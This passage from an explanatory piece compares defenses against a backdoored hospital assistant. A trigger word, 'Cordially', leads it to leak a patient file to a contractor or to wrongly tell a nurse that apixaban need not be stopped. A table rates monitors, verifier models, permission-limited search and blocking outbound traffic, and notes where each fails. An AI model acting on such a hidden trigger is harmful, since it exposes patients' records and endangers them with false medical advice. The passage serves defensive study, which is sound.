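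None of these limits stops a false answer. The model can wrongly tell a nurse that she does not need to stop apixaban just by reading her question and writing a reply, which any assistant must be allowed to do. It does not need a confidential file, a tool or a connection to the attacker.

### What would have worked in the hospital

The table applies these measures to the contractor's attack and to three variants of it. "Probably" and "possibly" mark inferences, because no published experiment has tested all of them on a system like this.

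| Measure | Patient file copied to the contractor | The same file in disguised form | A doctor's data sent out through a tool | False advice on apixaban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-direction monitor | Probably, if the base model is known and "Cordially" is absent from earlier traffic | Probably, on the same conditions | Possibly, but a common medical word as trigger may already count as normal | Possibly, with the same difficulty |
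| ConfGuard | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if it also monitors tool calls | Only if the wording is fixed and long enough |
| Check for overlap with the documents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separate model compares answer and question | Probably | Yes, in most published tests | No | Probably not |
| Separate model compares answer and documents | No, because the copy agrees with them | Possibly | No | Probably, if the documents cover the point |
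| Search limited to what the user may read | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No outbound traffic | No, because the answer appears on his own screen | No | Yes | No |

If the search had returned only documents the contractor was allowed to read, "Cordially" would still have activated the backdoor, but the model could have copied out only those documents. The report with the patient's name would not have been in the prompt.

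The hospital can also guard against the false advice without relying on a second model's judgement. The software can copy the relevant passage from the retrieved guideline, without sending it through the generator, and show it next to the answer. A nurse who reads "There is no need to stop apixaban" beside a passage that says 48 hours has a good reason to telephone the pharmacist. This only works if she reads the passage, and busy people often don't.
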